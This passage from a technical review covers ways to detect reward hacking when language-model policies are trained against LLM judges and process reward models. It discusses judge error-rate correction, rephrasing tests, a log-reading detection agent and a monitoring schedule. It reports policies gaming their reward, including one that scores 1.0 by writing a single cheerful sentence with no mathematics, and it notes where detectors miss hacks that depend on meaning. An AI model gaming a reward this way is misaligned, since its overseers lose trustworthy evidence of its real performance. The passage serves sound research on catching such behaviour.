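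The methods also differ in which labels a developer can reuse. PPI++ needs labels on answers from the policy under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the Rogan–Gladen error rates can in principle be reused for several models if the judge makes errors at the same rate on each. Lee and colleagues cite as an advantage that their estimate stays unbiased when the test answers differ from the labelled ones. That holds if the share of right answers changes but the judge's error rates don't. Training against a judge tends to change those error rates, so old labels aren't safe to reuse with either method.

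The correction can work well for a fixed set of material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones. The labelled set contained no pairs of two human-written comments. The researchers say the same error rates plausibly apply to those pairs, but they have not tested this.

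Comparing two systems requires more labels than scoring one, because both estimates are uncertain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled answers for each of two versions of a system. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197, which includes zero, so it doesn't establish which version was better.

### Rewriting the answers and scoring them again

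If a policy has earned its reward through better content, its answers should keep their scores when reworded. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using scores from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the reward. They then tested the trained model on the following year's problems.

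The untrained policy's answers scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's 0.641. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's answers without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

The other 57% does not count as improvement, because the policy's accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%. The rephrased solutions probably kept other features that the reward model scored highly, such as elaborate but flawed steps. Rephrasing exposes only the inflation that depends on wording, so a score that does not drop is very weak evidence of improvement.

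The 43% is also uncertain, because the comparison doesn't include rephrased answers from the untrained policy. If rephrasing also lowered those answers' scores by 0.05, the gain between rephrased answers would be 0.276, and only 30% of the original gain would have disappeared. A rewriting model can also introduce errors, fix existing ones, or add a style that the judge scores higher. For their main set of rewrites, Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to check that the meaning was unchanged, and they inspected pairs themselves when the score changed by more than 0.5.

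Testing the reward model before training would have given little warning. When the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions, the score from a larger Skywork model fell by only 0.02 on average. The test has to use the trained policy's answers, because training may have pushed them towards the wording that the reward model overrates.

In a second run, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward, the policy learned to reply with only one cheerful sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. Because the reward model checks for wrong steps and the sentence contains none, a rephrased version would probably have scored just as well, and the test would then have missed the inflation entirely.

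Tiwari and colleagues also tested changes that should lower a score. When they altered the numbers in a question but kept the old solution, the average score fell by 0.85 with the Qwen reward model and by 0.45 with Skywork. When they deleted the question, it fell by only 0.07 with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork. Qwen did better on the altered numbers, yet the policy trained with it ended up writing no mathematics, so a good result on one such test isn't much protection.

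Rephrasing needs only one rewrite and one new score per answer. It suits open-ended tasks without an answer key, although nobody seems to have established how much of a prompted judge's inflation it typically removes.

### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built an agent to search the thousands of unread answers in training logs for signs of hacking, and tested it on the six runs in CHERRL in which the policy exploited a planted bias. For each answer, the agent receives the training step, the prompt, the text, the rubric and the judge's total score, but not the clean score, the bonus or any description of the bias. It can sample answers from different steps, count words and patterns, write its own analysis code and keep a list of hypotheses. It then estimates the step at which hacking began and gives its evidence.

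Wang and colleagues defined the onset with thresholds, and varying the thresholds gives a range of steps. The agent's better version, based on Qwen3.5-plus, came close in most runs:

| Task and planted bias | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Instruction-following, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instruction-following, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
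| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Medical, warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

Four estimates fall within the range, and the other two are 5 and 6 steps early. The estimates are averages over repeated trials, so a single trial can be further off. The agent cost about 5 cents per run. A much simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps and kept no memory between them, cost a third of a cent and missed three of the six runs. Giving it the judge's scores didn't help.

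The agent's behavior on runs without hacking is unknown, because every run in the test contained hacking. Wang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, although they had also trained policies that didn't exploit a bias. This gap is serious because answers change in many ways during successful training, and an agent asked to look for hacking may find a harmless change suspicious.

The agent also had the complete log, so it could see how each habit developed before deciding when it had begun. During a live run, the later answers wouldn't exist yet. The agent was better at dating the change than at identifying it. In the medical run that rewarded particular words, it noticed the phrase "feel free" but described the problem as answers getting longer. A developer who acted on that description might have added a length penalty and done nothing about the phrase.

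Planted biases are fairly easy to detect, but subtler hacking may be harder to find. Gupta and Joshi cite tests on coding agents in which a language-model detector scored 0.63 overall, where 1 is perfect, but between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that depended on meaning. Even when a detector is right, it only identifies a feature that has become common among high-scoring answers. Checking whether those answers are better still requires an answer key or human labels.

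### An order for the tests

Before training, a team can divide its hidden questions in two, one half for monitoring and one for a single final check. It can then grade a few hundred of the untrained policy's answers and multiply the judge's false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. The product is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, which Zhou uses as a risk score. It is 0.51 when Qwen3-4B judges its own answers, and can't exceed 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose judge accepted 13% of wrong answers. The product ranks setups by risk but doesn't predict how much training will inflate the judge's scores. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure serves a similar purpose for individual patterns.

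The team can also test for inflation without training the policy. The policy writes, say, 16 answers to each question, the judge picks the one it rates highest, and the team checks these picks against the answer key. If selection raises the judge's pass rate but not accuracy, training on the same judge is likely to do the same.

During training, the team can grade new answers to the monitoring questions every 50 or 100 steps and plot the results beside the judge score. If the judge score keeps rising over several checks but the monitoring results don't improve, the team should pause the run. One flat result isn't enough reason to pause, because 100 labels have a margin of error of up to 10 points. For problems that have final answers but no answer key, a judge that commits to its own answer before grading is a reasonable substitute. With rubrics, the self-internalization gap can help the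 team decide when to spend more on labels.

The log-reading agent is cheap enough to run at the same intervals. When it flags a suspicious feature, a person can count that feature at widely spaced steps, find where it rises, and read more closely around that point. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that the feature is rare before the rise, increases clearly, and persists in later answers that still score well.

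After training, the team can have people compare old and new answers to the questions it set aside, without telling them which is which. Results for each kind of question matter as well as the average, since Yue and Vance's policies lost whole categories with little effect on the total. Rephrasing both sets of answers and correcting win rates for length and style can then help explain a gap between the judge's ratings and people's. Gupta and Joshi recommend publishing the judge's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.
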